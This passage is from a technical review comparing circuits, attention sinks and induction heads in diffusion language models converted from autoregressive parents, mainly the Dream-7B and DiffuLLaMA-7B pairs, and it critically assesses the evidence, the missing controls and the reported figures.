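Even if both models share a necessary structure, the converted model may not have inherited it, because training could lead both models to that structure from any starting weights. Inheritance and convergence can also both occur, if conversion preserves a structure that would have developed anyway.

The five standards differ in how well they separate these explanations. Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the numbering of heads is arbitrary. If two independently trained models both develop a name mover in layer 24, there is no reason for it to be head 24 in both. Finding the same numbered heads in the same roles before and after conversion is strong evidence that the converted model inherited them. A matching MLP is weaker evidence because each layer has only one.

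Similar depth and similar algorithms are even weaker evidence that a circuit survived, because models can develop the same components independently. Tigges and colleagues found that separately trained Pythia models of different sizes developed name mover heads after similar amounts of training, between 2 and 8 billion tokens. This convergence may extend to diffusion models, since LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, recalls facts at a similar site to the autoregressive LLaMA-3.

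Comparison with a native diffusion model can show whether the same algorithm develops at the same relative depth without a parent, but not whether particular edges were inherited. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so an edge overlap between LLaDA-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would be meaningless. LLaDA-8B and its successor are the available controls at this size, and both are rough. Ye and colleagues trained a closer match from scratch alongside their trial conversion of LLaMA3.2, but that network has only 1 billion parameters.

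Another control is to continue training the original model on next-word prediction, using the conversion data. Gong and colleagues did this with GPT-2 medium but compared only benchmark scores. Such training could change circuits considerably, since Tigges and colleagues found that a circuit's components can shift substantially late in training even though the objective stays the same. If the control's circuit drifts as far from the original as the converted model's does, there is no reason to blame the diffusion objective or the open attention mask. No such control appears to exist for either of the main 7B pairs. A control for LLaMA-2-7B would need less training than one for Qwen2.5-7B, because its conversion used about a ninth as many tokens.

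Repeating the conversion with different random seeds, which vary the data order and the choice of masked words, would separate systematic changes from those specific to one run. If several converted models all acquire the same new edges, diffusion training probably favours those edges. If they differ from one another as much as from the parent, the lost edges may reflect little more than random drift. Such repeated runs also seem to be missing for the main 7B pairs. Starting with the short, adapter-based conversions by Kuiper and Bagheri would take little compute, although these conversions change far fewer weights.

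Kong and colleagues used none of these three controls. Their comparisons can show that a converted model's circuit differs from its parent's, but not that diffusion training in particular caused the difference.

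## Task circuits before and after diffusion training

Kong and colleagues traced circuits in both main pairs, Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. They concluded that the converted model largely keeps its parent's circuit when the words before the blank determine the answer, but relies on different connections, most of them in earlier layers, when the answer depends on the whole sequence. Their figures support the shift to earlier layers fairly well. The claim that the converted model keeps its parent's circuit holds for the LLaMA pair, with qualifications, but mostly fails for the Qwen pair.

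### Four tasks and an entropy rule

Two of the four tasks are standard test cases for circuits. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it has to complete a sentence such as "The siege lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. The other two tasks seem better suited to a model that can use context on both sides. In Countdown, the model has to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. In semantic infilling, it has to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a passage.

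Kong and colleagues call the first two tasks "causal" and the last two "global", or in plainer terms prefix-bound and whole-sequence. To avoid sorting tasks by intuition, they measure how much the text after a token helps a masked diffusion model to predict it:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the token at position $t$ given only the earlier tokens, and the second is its uncertainty given all the other tokens. If the earlier words leave four equally likely candidates and the later words rule out three of them, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0, so the gap is 2 bits. Tasks with a positive gap count as whole-sequence, and the rest count as prefix-bound.

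The predictions come from Dream-7B, one of the models under study, but the native diffusion model LLaDA-8B gives the same grouping, so this is a smaller concern than what the rule measures. If the model's probabilities were exact, the gap would equal the information that later text adds about the token, which can't be negative on average. It would be zero whenever nothing follows the token, as in the store sentence and the sentence about the siege. So the rule may do little more than detect whether a task has text after the blank. It would also count most words in the middle of ordinary prose as whole-sequence, since the words after a blank nearly always narrow down what can fill it.

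The rule also groups two rather different tasks. In infilling, some of the evidence comes after the blank, where an autoregressive model can't use it unless the prompt moves it to the front. In Countdown, the integers and the target all come before the answer, as the names do in the store sentence. Countdown is hard because the dozen or so tokens in the answer have to fit together.

### The examples and the tracing

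Conversion made both models worse at the prefix-bound tasks and better at the whole-sequence ones:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B → Dream-7B | LLaMA-2-7B → DiffuLLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 95.6% → 90.2% | 97.2% → 87.6% |
| Greater-than | 96.2% → 91.8% | 94.3% → 83.2% |
| Countdown | 23.6% → 47.7% | 25.3% → 32.2% |
| Infilling | 63.2% → 75.3% | 64.0% → 69.5% |

Kong and colleagues used 500 examples per task that both models in a pair answered correctly, because a circuit traced on wrong answers would be hard to interpret. About 85% of the indirect object identification examples met this condition, but only about 20% of the Countdown examples did. The restriction leaves out more than half of the Countdown problems that Dream-7B can solve, because Qwen2.5-7B gets them wrong. On those problems, Dream-7B is presumably more likely to do something its parent did not, so the selection should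 make the two Countdown circuits look more alike than they would on the full set.

For each model and task, the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the 1,000 with the largest absolute scores. To make the corrupted prompts, they changed the same part of the context for both models, so that the correct answer changed, and left the masks in place. This keeps the comparison fair, but it makes components that process the mask symbol itself hard to detect. If Dream-7B has heads that only locate the masks, their output will be much the same for the original and corrupted prompts, so they will score near zero.

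### Depth and overlap in the eight cases

Both circuits in a comparison have 1,000 edges, so an edge overlap of $J$ means $2000J/(1+J)$ shared edges. The table gives the overlap that Kong and colleagues report, the resulting number of shared edges, and each circuit's centre of gravity.

| Task | Pair | Edge overlap | Shared edges (of 1,000) | Centre, original | Centre, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
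| Indirect object | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
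| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The depth results are the most regular. The centre of the Countdown circuit moves almost 12 layers earlier in both pairs, and the centre of the infilling circuit moves 9 to 10. The indirect-object circuit moves slightly later. Chance variation in the prompts is unlikely to explain these shifts, because the 95% intervals from resampling extend no more than about one layer either side of each. Kong and colleagues also report that the pattern persists when they keep as few as 50 edges.

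On Countdown, Dream-7B outscored its parent model by 24 percentage points and DiffuLLaMA-7B outscored its own by 7, but their circuits shifted by the same amount. The extra early-layer processing may therefore have more to do with how a diffusion model handles this kind of task than with solving it better.

Greater-than complicates the division between prefix-bound and whole-sequence tasks. It is prefix-bound, but its circuit moves 4.3 layers earlier in the Qwen pair and 5.6 in the LLaMA pair, about a sixth of the network's depth in each case. The infilling result also depends on the number of denoising steps. In a check with two or four steps, the centre of Dream-7B's infilling circuit was at about layer 10.6 instead of 3.8. That is about 3 layers earlier than in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller shift than the one for greater-than. Countdown is then the only task with a very large shift, so a general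 rule about whole-sequence tasks would be based on one example.

Edge overlap only partly supports the claim. In the LLaMA pair, the tasks fall in the order the claim predicts, with 162 and 102 shared edges on the prefix-bound tasks and 62 and 35 on the others, all far above chance. But DiffuLLaMA-7B has lost 84% of the original edges on indirect object identification and 90% on greater-than, so it is hard to call those circuits largely preserved.

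Dream-7B shares more edges with its Qwen parent on infilling (367) than on indirect object identification (324), whereas the claim requires the opposite. The difference may be noise, since the 95% intervals for the overlaps are 0.191 to 0.263 on infilling and 0.174 to 0.214 on indirect object identification, but there is no sign of greater overlap on indirect object identification. On infilling, Dream-7B also keeps over a third of the original edges even though the centre of the circuit moves ten layers, so a circuit can shift in depth and still retain many of its edges.

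Overlap among the most influential components divides the tasks differently again. For each circuit, Kong and colleagues ranked the heads and MLPs by the total score of their edges and compared the top 100. In the Qwen pair, the two models share about 68 of these components on greater-than and 60 on infilling, but only 19 on indirect object identification and 17 on Countdown. Each of the two kinds of task therefore includes one task with high overlap and one with low overlap. Qwen2.5-7B has 812 heads and MLPs in all, so two random sets of 100 would share about 12, and the overlaps of 17 and 19 are not much above chance. In the LLaMA pair, the models share between 15 and 22 components on every task, with the same number for infilling and indirect object identification.

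Overlap also depends on the corrupted prompt. The newest version of the paper includes a harder corruption for indirect object identification, which gives an edge overlap of 0.390, about twice the higher of the two figures in the table. Changing the corrupted prompt can therefore alter the score more than switching from one kind of task to the other.

### What happened when the researchers removed parts

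The ablations show that the converted models need at least some of the structure identified by tracing. Removing the edges that Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B share reduced accuracy on indirect object identification to 28.1%, though the control for this test was lenient. Those edges make up only a third of each circuit.

For Countdown, Kong and colleagues removed early-layer parts of the converted model's circuit. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% after they removed control parts. The answer evidently depends on the early layers, and the circuit's concentration there isn't just an artefact of the gradient estimate.

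This dependence may not be new, since damage to the first few layers harms any transformer because every later layer builds on their output. Removing the same parts from the parent model, Qwen2.5-7B, would show whether it depends on them less. If its accuracy fell just as far, the ablation would not show an effect of conversion.

The starting accuracy of 91.2% is also puzzling, because Dream-7B solves 47.7% of the full set of Countdown problems and DiffuLLaMA-7B solves 32.2%. If the ablation used only the problems that both models in a pair answer correctly, the starting accuracy would be 100%. It must use another set of problems or another way of scoring, perhaps by token instead of by whole expression. The drop of 56 points is large under any scoring method, but it can't be read as a share of the accuracy in the earlier table.

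### The thirty strongest edges

An overlap score gives the first edge in the ranking the same weight as the thousandth. Kong and colleagues also publish the 30 strongest edges of each circuit for indirect object identification and Countdown, so the top of the ranking can be examined separately. The counts that follow come from matching these lists by hand, not from Kong and colleagues. Two edges match if they have the same source, the same destination and, for an edge into a head, the same input (query, key or value).

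The second column of counts compares each converted model with its parent on the wrong task. It serves as a baseline, because some edges appear in almost any circuit.

| Converted model and task | Matches with parent, same task | Matches with parent, other task |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuLLaMA-7B, indirect object | 20 | 1 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B, Countdown | 3 | 4 |
| Dream-7B, indirect object | 3 | 1 |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 12 | 6 |

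For the LLaMA pair, the edge lists support the claim much more strongly than the overlap scores do. Two thirds of the strongest edges for indirect object identification survive, and almost none of them are generic. DiffuLLaMA-7B's Countdown circuit resembles its parent's circuit for a different task about as much as it resembles its parent's Countdown circuit, so there is no sign at this level that anything specific to Countdown survived.

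The Qwen pair shows the reverse. Dream-7B keeps 12 of Qwen2.5-7B's strongest edges on arithmetic, the whole-sequence task, and 3 on indirect object identification, the prefix-bound task. Judging by the baseline, half of those 12 may be generic, but the other six are still more than 3. Qwen2.5-7B's strongest edges for the two tasks have eight in common, so its strongest edges for indirect object identification overlap more with its own for arithmetic than with Dream-7B's for the same sentences.

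DiffuLLaMA-7B seems to have inherited the early part of LLaMA-2-7B's circuit for indirect object identification, but the last part has new members. LLaMA-2-7B's list for this task has 19 edges between components in layers 0 to 6, and 17 of them are also in DiffuLLaMA-7B's list. The other 11 edges in LLaMA-2-7B's list run from later heads and MLPs directly to the output, and only 3 of those remain. For example, head 9 of layer 18 has a strong edge to the output in LLaMA-2-7B. In DiffuLLaMA-7B, its strong edge goes to head 7 of layer 28, which passes its own result to the output and isn't in LLaMA-2-7B's list.

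The change at the end of the network is larger in the Qwen pair. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 30 strongest edges for indirect object identification, 21 go directly to the output, most of them from attention heads in the last few layers. Dream-7B has only 5 such edges. It has 19 edges from one MLP to another, mostly in the middle of the network, compared with one in Qwen2.5-7B's list. Perhaps Dream-7B builds up the name gradually across many MLPs instead of having a few late heads copy it to the output, but the lists can't establish this because they don't show what each edge carries. The strongest connections are of a different type even though "largely preserved" ought to be most accurate for this model pair and task.

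These changes seem to count against the hypothesis that the output shift protects the last stage of a circuit. In the LLaMA pair, the edges into the output changed more than the early edges did, and in the Qwen pair only 3 of the 21 edges into the output remain. The protection should be strongest in this task, because the blank follows a visible word. A weaker form of the hypothesis could still hold, because the lists identify components but not positions. The same computation may still happen at the word "to", but in different heads.

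Countdown shows a different pattern again in the Qwen pair. Of the 14 edges that run into the output in Qwen2.5-7B's list of strongest edges, 8 are also in Dream-7B's. Dream-7B has 14 of its 30 strongest edges in layers 0 and 1, compared with 2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Its other 16 are in layers 21 to 27, so the circuit's centre of gravity, at layer 4.8, falls where it has none of its strongest edges. At least among these edges, Dream-7B keeps much of the late part of the circuit and adds a new early stage, so "moved to earlier layers" is a misleading description.

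On Countdown, DiffuLLaMA-7B comes closer to a real shift toward early layers, with 29 of its 30 strongest edges in layers 0 to 6. However, half of the 30 start from the layer 1 MLP, which is the source of none of the edges in LLaMA-2-7B's list. An edge's score depends partly on how much the source's output differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so one component with a large difference can put many edges into the ranking. Removing that MLP and tracing the circuit again would be a useful check before concluding that DiffuLLaMA-7B spreads arithmetic across its early layers.

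The Countdown lists for the Qwen pair may not be fully reliable. An overlap of 0.008 implies about 16 shared edges among the top 1,000. If 12 of these are in both models' top 30, the other 970 edges in each circuit have only about 4 in common, which is possible but odd. The 12 matches would also make the overlap of the top 50 edges at least 0.14, which doesn't fit the overlaps that Kong and colleagues report for smaller circuits. An earlier version of the paper contains the same lists, so they may come from an older run than the overlap scores. If so, the reversal in the Qwen pair could disappear in an updated list. The infilling result, which also goes against the claim, would remain because it comes from the overlap scores.

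### One step or many

The tasks also differ in how many tokens and denoising steps they require. Indirect object identification requires one token in one step. Countdown requires 12 tokens and 12 steps in the Qwen pair, and 13 of each in the LLaMA pair. Kong and colleagues trace a circuit at every step and then combine the scores. In Countdown, the whole expression is missing at the first step and most of it is visible at the last, so the combined circuit averages over quite different problems.

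More than 70% of the selected heads and MLPs stay the same from step to step, and most of the variation is in the edges between them. An earlier version of the paper reported more than 90%. With either figure, Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B seem to use a fairly stable set of components throughout generation and change the connections as masked tokens are filled in. A component that is important at one step will probably be important at the next, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor or edit a converted model.

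Averaging across steps also makes the comparison with the parent harder to interpret. Some edges missing from the combined Countdown circuit might be present at the late steps, when most of the expression is filled in and the problem resembles ordinary next-word prediction, but averaging could push them below the cut-off. Comparing the circuits at each step would reveal this, and might show that Dream-7B relies increasingly on its parent's circuit as it nears the end of an answer.

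Because Countdown has many steps and indirect object identification has one, the number of steps could explain some of what looks like an effect of the task. In the infilling check, the centre of the circuit moved by almost seven layers when the number of steps changed, which suggests that this is a serious possibility. Masking a single token in finished Countdown expressions, sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle, could separate the two effects. Every example would then require predicting one token in one step, and only the presence of later text would vary. If the circuit still moved to the early layers for tokens in the middle, the case for task structure as the explanation would be much stronger.

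### Causes, versions and related work

Even a clean difference between tasks would not show what caused it, because conversion changes many things at once. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute their results to the adaptation as a whole. They also decline to draw conclusions from differences in size between the two pairs, which is sensible because the starting models and recipes differ so much. Their main argument is that the same pattern appears in both pairs. This is true of depth but not of overlap, since infilling has the second-highest overlap of the four tasks in one pair and the lowest in the other.

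The paper's claims have become more cautious over successive versions. An earlier version named only indirect object identification and Countdown as its tasks. The paper previously described converted models as abandoning the original pathways on whole-sequence tasks, whereas the newest abstract describes a process that "selectively preserves or reorganizes inherited computation". The newest version also drops the faithfulness figure of 0.6 and uses 1,000 edges as a convenient equal size for all models, without suggesting that they form a complete circuit. The central numbers have hardly changed. For the Qwen pair, the centres of gravity on indirect object identification and Countdown are within a tenth of a layer of the earlier values.

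No independent group appears to have repeated the study. The closest work on the same model is *Dream Diary*, by Tseng, Thasin and colleagues, which examines how the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B behaves on arithmetic. It leaves the causal analysis, including the search for neurons that do the arithmetic, to future work. A replication with the published weights would take little compute, since the original circuit tracing took less than 10 GPU-hours per model.

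In *Masked Diffusion Training Induces Resampling-like Carry Representations in Addition*, Jeong and Park trained one-layer transformers from scratch to add six-digit numbers, using only examples that required limited carrying. On sums with more than two carries, the masked diffusion models did better than the autoregressive ones, but resampling the training data largely closed the gap. Most of the apparent benefit of the diffusion objective could therefore be obtained by changing the training examples.

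One-layer models that only do addition are very different from Dream-7B, and neither kind started from the other's weights. Still, Countdown is an arithmetic task, so the new training text could account for some of the early-layer shift in Dream-7B. Further next-word training of Qwen2.5-7B on the same text would show how much, but that control is missing.

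## Attention patterns: sinks, neighbouring-token heads and induction

Circuit tracing identifies the heads that matter for a task but not which tokens they attend to, which the attention weights show directly. Some of the best-known attention patterns in autoregressive models depend on the causal mask, so conversion could easily change them.

Several groups have measured attention sinks in Dream-7B, where moving sinks have largely replaced the fixed sink typical of autoregressive models. Other researchers have studied neighbouring-token heads and induction heads (which copy repeated text) in autoregressive models and in small diffusion models trained from scratch. Nobody appears to have looked for these heads in a converted model.

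### Why autoregressive models attend to the first token

An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. A name mover head, for example, has nothing to copy in a sentence without names. It does the least harm by attending to a token with a small value vector, because it then adds little to the residual stream.

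The causal mask makes the first token well suited to being an attention sink. It is the only token that every position can attend to, and its hidden state never depends on the rest of the text.

However, sinks don't require a causal mask. BERT has no causal mask, and Su and colleagues describe early heads in it that often attend to a marker at the start of the text, middle heads that attend to a separator marker, and deep heads that attend to full stops. Conversion might therefore move the sinks without getting rid of them.

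### Moving sinks in Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, examined the instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, LLaDA-8B and MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model trained further from LLaDA-8B. For each head, they calculated how much attention a position $j$ receives on average from all $S$ positions in the text:

$$\bar A_j=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}A_{ij}$$

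Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A position counts as a sink if its score exceeds the average score of the other positions by a set threshold. The stated threshold is 3, which an average of attention weights can never reach, so the score was presumably a sum. All three models have sinks. In Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, many of them move or vanish from one denoising step to the next.

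In Dream-7B, a sink often starts at the rightmost masked token and moves left as the model fills in the text, especially in early layers. In LLaDA-8B, sinks tend to form on punctuation, white space and end-of-text tokens. Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream-7B relies on position because it began as an autoregressive model, whereas LLaDA-8B learned from the start to use structurally important tokens.

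This is weak evidence for inheritance. The parent's sink would be at the first token, not at the right-hand end, so at most Dream-7B kept a tendency to choose sinks by position. The mask symbol also accounts for about a third of the detected sinks in both models (32% in Dream-7B and 37% in LLaDA-8B), so the contrast between choosing sinks by position and by content is not sharp. MMaDA-8B has mostly static sinks although it descends from LLaDA-8B, so later training can change sink behaviour without conversion from an autoregressive model.

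The two models also used different generation orders in this study. LLaDA-8B filled one block at a time from left to right, while Dream-7B could fill any position. A sink on the rightmost mask has to move when the model fills that position, so some of the movement may just reflect the order of generation. Papers disagree about that order. *MDPO* (2025) reports that Dream-7B is more confident about earlier blanks, much as an autoregressive model would be, and that LLaDA-8B is confident at both ends. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes LLaDA as working almost from left to right and Dream as more flexible, and attributes the difference mainly to decoding strategy. Running both models with the same decoding procedure would make their sinks easier to compare.

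*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Dream and LLaDA with Llama and Qwen, Dream's parent family, using attention averaged over all the heads in each layer. In Qwen and Llama, the first token alone absorbed a very large share of attention across the layers. In Dream and LLaDA, all the sinks in a layer together absorbed less than that. The researchers call the diffusion pattern "attention floating" because the most attended positions shift between layers and between steps.

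They also placed a document containing the answer to a question at different points among ten documents. In Dream and LLaDA, the strongest flow of attention moved with the document, while in Qwen and Llama it stayed at the start of the text. Dream therefore resembles LLaDA, a native diffusion model, more than the Qwen family it came from, at least in this averaged view.

Averaging can hide sinks that appear in only a few heads. This may be why the mask symbol makes up 2% of the sinks that Dai and colleagues found, compared with about a third in the head-by-head analysis by Rulli and colleagues. The published list of common sink tokens also includes LLaDA's mask symbol but not Dream's, so it may not be very informative about Dream.

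Dai and colleagues link floating attention to better use of supplied documents. When given relevant passages, diffusion models gained an average of 19.5 points on question-answering tasks, and autoregressive models gained 8.5. Most of that difference comes from LLaDA, which gained 25.7 points. Dream, the converted model, had a much smaller advantage, gaining 13.2 points compared with Qwen's 9.6. The researchers didn't alter the attention patterns to test whether the gains depended on them.

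*SparseD* (2025) found that individual heads in Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B have distinct attention patterns that stay mostly similar throughout denoising. Even in an unusual Dream-7B head, the similarity between steps remained above 60%. A head could therefore keep a stable role even as its attention sinks move.

### Blocking attention to the sinks

Rulli and colleagues tested whether the models rely on attention sinks by preventing every head from attending to its 1, 5 or 10 strongest sinks. They measured accuracy on GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), with Llama-3.1-8B as the autoregressive comparison.

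| Model | GSM8K: none, 1, 5, 10 sinks blocked | HumanEval: none, 1, 5, 10 sinks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82%, 79%, 78%, 75% | 60%, 64%, 61%, 57% |
| LLaDA-8B | 76%, 75%, 73%, 55% | 37%, 37%, 39%, 35% |
| MMaDA-8B | 54%, 53%, 54%, 37% | 16%, 16%, 18%, 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85%, 2%, 2%, 1% | 66%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

Blocking one sink destroyed Llama-3.1-8B's performance but hardly affected the diffusion models. The reported loss of less than 1% for these models is too low for Dream-7B, which lost 3 percentage points on GSM8K. Dream-7B's 4-point gain on HumanEval is probably noise, since each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

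With ten sinks blocked, Dream-7B lost only 7 points on GSM8K, while LLaDA-8B lost 21. This suggests that Dream-7B did not keep an autoregressive model's dependence on a single sink, which should have made it the most fragile of the three diffusion models.

The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B is less controlled, because the researchers did not test the model Dream-7B was converted from and chose the sinks differently for the diffusion models. For those models they used the attention weights from the previous denoising step, so the block could miss a sink that had since moved. For Llama-3.1-8B they used the last token's attention, and that model's sink rarely moves. Some of the diffusion models' robustness may therefore come from blocking the wrong position.

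Another explanation, from Rulli and colleagues, is that a diffusion model can postpone any token whose prediction a blocked sink has made uncertain, whereas an autoregressive model has to produce the next token immediately. Forcing Dream-7B to fill its blanks from left to right, one per step, would show how much the ability to postpone tokens matters.

### What the sinks do

Although the sinks move, they seem to have the same function as in autoregressive models. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary tokens in both Dream and LLaDA. The average length was 3.15 for sinks and 7.79 for other tokens in Dream, and 2.36 and 7.60 in LLaDA.

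A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so its length cannot exceed the weighted average of their lengths:

$$\lVert o_i\rVert\le\sum_j A_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ and $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. With Dream's averages, a head that puts 80% of its attention on a sink and 20% on ordinary tokens has an output no longer than about 4.1, compared with 7.8 if it attended only to ordinary tokens. Attending to a sink limits the head's output but, at these lengths, doesn't eliminate it.

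LLaDA has the same pattern even though it was not converted from an autoregressive model, so Dream may not have inherited the pattern from its autoregressive parent. Any network with softmax attention may learn to put spare attention on tokens with small value vectors.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that moving sinks make diffusion models less stable, so they added a dedicated sink token that every other token can attend to but that can attend only to itself. A causal mask gives an autoregressive model's first token the same attention pattern, so adding the sink token restores a small part of the causal attention structure that conversion removed.

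They tested the idea in diffusion models converted from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across eight benchmarks, the extra token raised the average score by about 5 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger one. On most tests, it also helped a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The larger converted model was trained on more tokens (100 billion instead of 30 billion), so its smaller gain could be due to its size or to the extra training. They did not test a model as large as Dream-7B.

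The position of the sink token made almost no difference. In the smaller converted model, the average score over five benchmarks was 46.8 with the token at the start, 46.6 with it at the end and 38.7 without it. If many heads had kept a specific preference for the first position, a sink at the start should have worked better than one at the end. Setting the token's value vectors to zero preserved the benefit, which supports the idea that the token only has to absorb attention.

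### How induction works under a causal mask

Induction continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an autoregressive model can predict "Lovelace" by finding what followed the first "Ada".

Two kinds of head from the store-sentence example do this. A previous-token head marks "Lovelace" as following "Ada", and an induction head at the second "Ada" finds that mark and copies "Lovelace" to the output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" initially share no information for an attention head to match.

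The causal mask lets neighbouring-token heads attend only to earlier tokens. A converted model could inherit a previous-token head, but during conversion it would have to learn any head that attends to the next token.

Masking also makes the induction head's query harder to form. In the autoregressive model, the query comes from the visible word "Ada". A standard masked diffusion model makes its prediction at the blank, and every blank starts with the same embedding, so the model has to bring in information about the neighbouring words before it can search for a match.

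### Induction in both directions

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) worked out how diffusion models solve this problem. They trained small autoregressive and diffusion transformers from scratch on the same text. Both kinds of model had the same architecture, with one to three layers, 16 heads per layer and no MLPs.

Each test sequence contained 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, so the models could not rely on knowledge of ordinary language. The induction score is the increase in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a sequence that doesn't repeat, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). One-layer models scored near zero. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats when copying from an earlier passage and 4.07 when copying from a later one, which means the correct token became about 60 times more probable in both cases.

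In layer 0, a previous-token head and a next-token head write information about a blank's left and right neighbours into its hidden state, and do the same at the answer's position in the other copy of the sequence. In layer 1, four or five induction heads match this information and copy the answer to the blank. These heads put 25% to 70% of their attention on the answer's position, while the next-highest head puts about 3% there.

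Catruna and Radoi tested each neighbouring-token head by replacing its output with the head's average output over sequences that didn't repeat. The table gives the range over three training runs.

| Layers | Induction score, all heads active | Loss without previous-token head | Loss without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5–3.9 nats | 2.1–2.5 | 1.6–2.1 |
| 3 | 4.5–4.7 nats | 3.0–3.3 | 2.2–3.3 |

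The two losses can add up to more than the total score because both neighbours help the same induction heads find the answer. Heads that mark words two positions away matter less, with a loss of 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

In another test, the left neighbour of the blank supported one answer and the right neighbour supported a different one. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right neighbour, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the other answer.

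The diffusion models did better than the autoregressive ones only when they could see both sides of the blank. With two layers and only the left-hand neighbours visible, the diffusion models scored 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive models. At this scale, autoregressive training builds a stronger left-to-right circuit than diffusion training does, so conversion could weaken that circuit.

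Catruna and Radoi also found that attention in layer 0 computes roughly how much of the text is masked. When they copied this signal from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model became less certain of its prediction. This quantity is of no use to an autoregressive parent, so a converted model would probably have to learn to compute it. The signal, like other processing of masks, would be hard to detect with the circuit tracing used by Kong and colleagues.

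Because these experiments trained models from random weights, they show what diffusion training can build but not what a converted model keeps. The models are also tiny and had a normalisation step removed before the circuit was analysed. Large models with MLPs may use other methods.

### What Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B might keep

The output shift is a reason to expect the left-to-right circuit to survive in these two models. In "Ada \_\_\_ wrote", they still predict the missing word from the position of "Ada", so the induction head can form its query from "Ada" as it did before conversion. It can't do this if the word before the blank is also masked.

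The right-hand half of the circuit would have to be new, and it may differ from the one in the small diffusion models. Suppose the text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada [blank] wrote". The word "wrote" is one position to the right of "Lovelace" but two positions to the right of the second "Ada", where the converted model predicts the missing word. In the small models, a single next-token head supplies matching information at both places, but it could not do so here. Dream-7B might use heads with different offsets, or find the match at the blank and move the result one position left. No published experiment seems to distinguish these possibilities.

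Converted models can learn to use later words. Kuiper and Bagheri asked their four models to fill the blank in prompts such as "Answer: \_\_\_. COPY: apple" with the word after "COPY". They report that all four used the later text, even though training had changed only the heads' queries and values. The original models could not have used that text. The test does not identify the heads responsible, and following an instruction to copy is not the same as matching a repeated context.

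There also appears to be no head-by-head comparison of attention between a converted model and its parent. The closest result is the overlap that Kong and colleagues report among the top 100 components, but it measures how important components are rather than where heads attend. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) found that fully bidirectional conversion moves the weights further from the parent's than block-wise conversion does, but this doesn't show which heads change their behaviour.

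A direct test could give the same repeated random tokens to both models and score every head. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) provides suitable scores for attention to the previous token, to the token after an earlier match, to the first token and to a window of nearby tokens. A study of conversion would add scores for the next token and for matches later in the text. It would also measure the share of each head's attention that goes to later tokens:

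$$F=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j>i}A_{ij}$$

The share of attention that goes to later tokens is zero for every head in the parent and just under one half for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the text. Removing the parent's causal mask without any training would be a useful baseline, since some attention would immediately go to later tokens. To check whether a head has kept its old pattern, researchers could ignore the later tokens, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one and compare them with the parent's.

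*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found relatively few strong induction heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the parent of Dream-7B, and most were near the middle of the network. If heads with the same layer and head numbers also had high induction scores in Dream-7B, that would be strong evidence that Dream-7B inherited them. Blocking those heads in both models would then show whether they still did the copying.

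*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) lists previous-token heads in layers 27 to 30 of LLaMA-2-7B, such as head 13 of layer 30. They belong to a circuit that infers a rule from addition examples whose answers are off by one. Checking whether these heads survive in DiffuLLaMA-7B would be a demanding test, because the later part of the model's circuit for indirect object identification changed much more than the early part.

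## Features and hidden states: what keeps its form and what spreads out

Attention patterns show where a head reads, but not what it writes or how the model stores the result. Researchers have to look at the vectors inside the network to find that out.

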